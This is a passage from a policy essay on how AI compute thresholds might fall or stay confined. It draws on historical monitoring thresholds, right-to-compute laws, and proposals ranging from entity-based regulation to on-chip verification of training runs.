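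Indexing doesn't explain the differences either, because none of these thresholds was indexed. How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date does seem to matter. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the export limit, so manufacturers faced license requirements on machines they expected to sell widely. Inflation lowered the real value of the cash threshold over decades, perhaps too slowly for bank customers to organize against it. Compute gets cheaper much faster, so companies would notice sooner that a fixed compute threshold was starting to cover them.

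The lower limits on cold medicines lasted. Each extra record caused an ordinary customer little trouble, and the harm was easy to see because police were finding thousands of drug laboratories a year. The harm from unpaid tax on online sales was less visible. The $200 border order had a serious purpose, but it covered most customers of the affected shops, and judges found that officials had probably failed to consider the cost.

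Thresholds tended to rise again when people or companies with a lot to lose opposed them. Computer manufacturers did so through an industry group, and a shop owner in San Diego went to court. The makers of cold medicines also had sales to lose, but they paid for the system that tracked their customers because it let them keep selling without a prescription. An industry may therefore support monitoring if it expects stricter rules otherwise.

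Who can change a threshold affects how quickly it changes more than whether it rises or falls. The Treasury cut the border threshold and raised it again within six months. Congress took 18 years to go from regulating bulk powder to requiring pharmacy logs, and four years to reverse the $600 rule.

### What could lower compute thresholds

Compute records are already cheap to keep. Cloud companies meter their customers' use to bill them, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips requires data centers to find out who owns their customers. Nvidia has announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location. As with the cameras in Volokh's example, having these systems in place makes it easier to extend monitoring. A data center that already knows each customer's owner and capacity could apply a limit of 76 H100s almost as easily as one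 of 760. The saving doesn't extend to privately owned computers, which have no comparable systems.

A small model could also cause visible harm. Puri's estimates suggest that a single desktop chip could produce the material for a large fraud campaign. So far, though, the main US measures have responded to large-scale activity. The November rule followed leases of up to 100,000 chips, and the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic concerned two closed models that the company could switch off.

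Even a shocking incident might not lead to monitoring of small users. Congress took twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing to pass a law on retail sales of ammonium nitrate, and the government never finished the rule needed to implement it. If criminals used a model on a laptop to commit fraud, officials might find it easier to put new duties on banks and phone companies than to look for the laptop.

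Some thresholds can also change without new legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security can lower its limit on rented chips by issuing another rule, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold unless legislators object. But they can raise these limits just as easily. Within 18 months, the bureau stopped a worldwide license requirement from taking effect, loosened its review of some chip exports to China and then restricted rentals to Chinese companies.

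### What could hold them up or raise them

A threshold of a few hundred H100s would cover some universities and medium-sized companies. One low enough to cover personal computers would add gamers and hobbyists, most of whom would see no reason for officials to monitor them. They might react much as small online sellers and their defenders did to the $600 threshold, especially if each report took time or exposed private work.

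Governments might adopt a very low limit even though the overlap Puri found between harmful and ordinary computing should make it useless for finding criminals. They have tolerated large numbers of unhelpful records before. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5% of a decade's cash reports through the Treasury's search system, yet the threshold stayed at $10,000. Pharmacies record millions of innocent purchases to block a few. Too many records seem to force a limit up only when the people who pay for them can also change the rule.

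Chip makers have the money and motive to resist rules that cost them sales, but their results in 2026 were mixed. In January, the bureau made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under conditions. But by December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing despite objections from the semiconductor industry's trade association.

Chip makers' interests match those of ordinary users only up to a point. A rule that makes cloud companies keep records on their customers doesn't stop Nvidia from selling chips to those companies. Like the makers of cold medicines, chip makers may prefer tracking to a ban.

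### "Right to compute" laws

The most direct resistance has come from state legislatures. In April 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, which requires government restrictions on owning computers or using them lawfully to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025). One reason given in the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* is that federal and state governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" of this kind.

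The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes a model version of the law, says such a law moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. The Montana law still regulates AI by requiring companies to create a shutdown mechanism and review their risks every year, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article in favor of these laws.

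Other states have been slower to act. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, of which only New Hampshire's HB 1124 was moving at the time of the count. The state's House had approved it unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), but legislators then sent it for further study and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). They had already rejected a similar amendment to the state constitution in January (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

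It is hard to tell how much of the support for these bills comes from people worried about surveillance. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the bills appeared just as large companies were racing to build data centers. In Ohio, according to the Mackinac Center, the testimony against the bill concerned data centers' water use.

The laws would also do less to prevent monitoring than their name suggests. Montana's law covers restrictions on owning or using computers, and a duty to report a cluster may not count as one. A state law can't bind the federal government, which makes the export rules and would probably run any national chip registry. A later legislature can also repeal an ordinary law much more easily than it can remove a constitutional right.

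A stronger version of the right might help supporters of narrow monitoring. Volokh argues that a secure right can make moderate regulation easier to pass, because people who fear the next step no longer have to block the first one. A rule about a few huge clusters would meet a test like Montana's more easily than a rule about home computers would. If a national right included that test and courts enforced it, people who feared inspections of home computers would have less reason to oppose a register of large data centers.

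### How far to trust the comparison

These cases overrepresent thresholds that moved, because a limit that stays put and causes no trouble rarely attracts a study. Volokh suggested in 2003 also studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but did not happen. Computer ownership is one candidate. The US government licensed exports of fast computers for years, but those controls did not lead it to make Americans register the ones they kept.

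Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate at which thresholds fall. In three of them (cash reports, border orders and cold medicines), the rules ended up covering smaller real amounts than they had at the start. Even if the seven were a random sample, three out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%, at 95% confidence. The AI chip limits could count as a fourth, because they are stricter than the rules before October 2022, although in some ways looser than those of 2023. The cases also overlap, since the Treasury, which includes the tax agency, had a part in four of them and the Commerce Department ran both sets of export controls.

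It is also uncertain whether the earlier rules caused the later ones. The spread of methamphetamine might have pushed Congress toward retail controls even if it had never regulated bulk powder. To test this, a researcher would need to compare places that regulated bulk powder with places that didn't. Every US state was under the same federal controls on bulk sales, so comparing state laws can't settle the question.

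Some of the extensions also worked. State limits on cold medicine sales reduced the number of illegal laboratories by an estimated 36%, which probably prevented some fires and poisonings. A legislator who wanted only bulk controls in 1988 could later have had good reasons to support the pharmacy logs. But the confinement claim is a prediction about how far monitoring will spread, so it would be wrong if monitoring spread further, even if the wider monitoring were worthwhile. People who had accepted the first rule because of that prediction would still be subject to monitoring they had not agreed to.

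## Ways to keep monitoring narrow and what each gives up

A promise not to change a compute threshold is weak protection, because the officials who make it may have left office by the time small clusters become dangerous. Several researchers have instead proposed rules that would give officials less reason to monitor small clusters. Under these rules, officials would examine company accounts or test results, stop dangerous training early, or keep track of researchers. Other proposals put more effort into defending against misuse than into controlling AI.

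### Regulating large companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies that spend heavily on AI. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten US firms are building frontier systems. A regulator could identify these firms from their financial accounts, without counting FLOP or asking cloud companies about their customers.

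Some argue that compute is getting harder to define as well as less informative. Work after pre-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed experiments and runs that crashed and restarted. If a developer used a covered model to discover a more efficient design, lawmakers would also have to decide whether to cover models built on that design. A rule based on spending avoids most of these questions.

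A company-wide rule can also address dangers that don't show up in any one model's FLOP count, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole firms because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

A developer might try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier companies that this would be obvious.

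Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say about small developers with capable models. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, or 7% of the proposed spending threshold of $1 billion a year. Salaries and experiments add a lot, but a well-funded start-up could probably exceed California's compute threshold and still stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing such models are conceivable but would pose a serious risk to personal liberty. They add that the leading companies would need oversight even then, which is true but doesn't help a government decide what to do about other developers.

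Others prefer different tests. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* points out that several companies may build a model in stages, so no single developer bears the whole cost. A revenue test would mostly exempt start-ups, which a16z invests in. It would also exempt a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, which a spending test would cover. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told a California working group that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for now to thresholds based on the developer alone. California, New York and Illinois have since combined compute tests with developer-based ones, and Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* says a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would do the same nationally.

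Choosing companies by size limits how many of them officials monitor, but not how closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether monitoring would mean public disclosure, the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, or something in between.

### Testing the largest models and raising the threshold

Heim and Koessler's filter uses compute only to decide which models to test. The Transformer essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, adds a rule for raising the threshold. Leading companies tend to release models of similar size at about the same time. If a whole generation of models passes its tests, the regulator can raise the threshold above that generation and wait for the next one. Only a handful of developers would then have to comply at any time.

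Newsom suggested judging models by their actual risks instead of their compute. According to the essay, this would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many start-ups couldn't afford the tests. Other signs of a model's importance, such as its number of users, become known only after release.

Belfield likewise wants the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few systems. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in the scheme. Developers would then have a reason to come forward, so officials would have less need to search for them.

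If thresholds aren't raised, the number of models they cover will grow quickly. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when the United States adopted that threshold in 2023. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But officials don't always act on such forecasts. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the European Commission had not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

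One way around this delay is to define the frontier by capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is within a year of the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the definition moves forward without anyone amending it. However, developers can't know before training whether a model will qualify, as they can with a compute threshold. The definition might also cover more developers than its supporters expect. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched GPT-5 five months later, would probably have qualified despite being well under the EU's compute threshold.

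The timing of the tests also affects which models they cover. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. A rule that applies only at release would cover neither model if the smaller one is under the threshold, while a rule that applies during training would at least cover the larger one.

As the threshold rises, regulators lose sight of models that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. There is little reason to worry about smaller developers reaching those capabilities if they have already passed the tests. But if a generation fails, the regulator can restrict the large developer's model, while a rising threshold would leave smaller developers who later reach the same capability unrestricted. Transformer explicitly sets aside the question of whether thresholds should eventually fall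 for this reason.

### Stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them

Barnett proposes strict limits on training in return for leaving the use of existing models alone. Scher and colleagues base their treaty on the same bargain and, like Barnett, expect the bargain to end once somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference.

One proposal is to separate training from inference by limiting the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference did, so a data center with slow cables could serve users but not train large models. Inspectors would only have to check the cables. This may not work for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one such run, for INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates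 only once every 38 minutes.

Under the treaty, users' conversations could stay private, but the data centers would be closely monitored. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, possibly with tamper-proof cameras. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator already stations two inspectors at every commercial plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras around the world.

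The bargain also depends on acting in time. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that using existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A 2026 report from the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. This is the company's account of its own models on one problem. But if models can do much of the work of AI research, a ban on new training may come too late to leave all inference free.

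Many people would object to giving up useful models, perhaps for decades, over a danger nobody has measured. Scher and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is the reason for a low training limit. But a low limit also makes officials look for small clusters, so the plan spares AI users by monitoring many more chip owners.

The Institute for Progress report suggests a conditional alternative. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In the report's version of pacing, the government would define in advance which automated research was likely to cause severe risks. If a company did such research, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or new applications. The government would leave small developers alone, but it would have to know what the leading companies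 used their own models for.

### Restricting research into better training methods

Scher and colleagues would ban research into better general-purpose training methods so that their limit on training runs does not go out of date. They worry about sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

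The draft treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored sites. An international body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on similar ones. They might also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

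Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Monitoring 5,000 people might be enough while progress depends on large teams and expensive experiments. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be harder to find.

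Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private work, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. From 1994, an international center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they had less reason to sell their knowledge. The United States controlled cryptography as a military technology but loosened those controls in 1996. AI research is like cryptography in two ways: many companies want the results, and much of the knowledge is already public.

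Such a system could be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone else the plan means putting scientists under surveillance to prevent something that may not happen.

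Interviews with human researchers won't reveal all the research under way if AI models can search for better training methods. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that do research as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Officials would also have to check what models were working on, which is the inference monitoring that a training limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

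### Building defenses before capabilities spread

One approach is to accept that capabilities will spread and use the time before they do to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor this in *AI as Normal Technology*, as does Helen Toner in her writing on "adaptation buffers". Under this approach, governments would have little reason to monitor small clusters or personal computers.

The time available to adapt may be short, because the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose software companies need 18 months to protect power stations and hospitals from a new kind of cyberattack, and an open model that can carry it out appears after four. The targets would then be exposed for 14 months. Testing leading models before release would shorten that period, because work on defenses could begin sooner. Adaptation therefore works better with some monitoring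 of the largest developers.

The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations, two of which concern resilience directly. It wants federal security agencies to invest more in cyber defense, and Congress and health officials to invest in protection against biological threats. It chose measures that would have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risks never appeared, and it tried to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

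Even so, the report recommends a fair amount of monitoring. Six of its recommendations concern technology for verifying how others use AI chips, including ways for intelligence agencies to monitor compute without another country's help. Another is for the Commerce Department to track sales of US chips. The aim is to have these tools available in case the United States and China later agree to limits. But as Volokh's example of street cameras shows, paying for a system in advance makes it easier to use for purposes beyond the original one.

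The main danger for this strategy is that attacks could outpace defenses. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Even where defense is eventually possible, attackers may get the capability before defenders have protected everything. The Institute for Progress also takes this possibility seriously, noting that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work.

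Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the partial reply that the most advanced models are also likely to be the best at defense. Pilz and colleagues were more hopeful about this for cybersecurity than for biology. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

### Proving what a chip did without revealing the work

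Privacy-preserving verification could make several of these approaches less intrusive. A chip or its owner would prove one fact, for example that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. In one design, the chip periodically saves the model's weights during training and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the run and repeat them to see whether the results match. They could use a computer that both sides trust, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the model.

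Ansari assessed how ready such methods were in April 2026.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying work from power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Usable with cooperative owners, unproven against evasion |
| A counter on the chip | How many FLOP it has performed | Needs research and development |
| A sealed area on the chip | Which program ran | Available on single chips, not yet for large clusters |
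| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the developer described its training honestly | Needs research and development |

The classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If they were also wrong about 5% of other jobs, they would raise 500 false alarms for every 10,000 of those jobs.

Protecting a FLOP counter from tampering by the chip's owner is much harder than fitting it on the chip. One design would add 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. That is at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters, but they were built for debugging, and an owner might tamper with them.

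It would also be slow. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips had the feature. Even the faster schedule takes five and a half years. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall over that time by a factor of

3^5.5 = about 420.

A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start would then need about 2.4 x 10^23, which fewer than 80 H100s could perform in 90 days. By the time chips designed to verify the largest runs arrived, much smaller runs might have become a concern.

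Ansari also says perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A chip that proves only how many FLOP it performed reveals very little about its owner, but it can't show whether the owner was training a model on pathogen data. To rule that out, the chip would have to reveal something about the data.

These methods reduce what officials see but not how many people they have to watch, because every chip that could contribute to a violation still has to be in the system. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that checks on registered chips would still work if the threshold fell, because officials can check each chip separately, although the cost would rise with the number of owners. They expect the search for unregistered chips to fail first.

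Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies or unknown owners hold 3.4 million. If each chip were about as fast as an H100, 1% of those 3.4 million could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months. A method that protects the privacy of registered owners gives officials no information about chips they haven't found.

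### How the approaches compare

The table lists on-chip proofs last because they would supplement the other approaches. Someone would still have to decide which chips to cover.

| Approach | What officials monitor | Whom it spares | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate large companies | Spending and safety practices at a few firms | Small companies, universities and individuals | A small developer builds a dangerous model |
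| Test the largest models and raise the threshold | The largest training runs and their test results | Developers behind the frontier | Older dangerous capabilities spread |
| Stop dangerous training early | Chips, including those in small clusters | People who use existing models | A hidden run, or a dangerous model that already exists |
| Restrict research | Researchers and the organizations they work for | Owners of ordinary computers | A discovery by a small group or an AI system |
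| Build defenses | Leading developers, to get early warning | Nearly everyone else | An attack outpaces the defenses |
| Add on-chip proofs | One fact about the work on each registered chip | No chip owner, but users' content stays private | Chips that nobody has registered |
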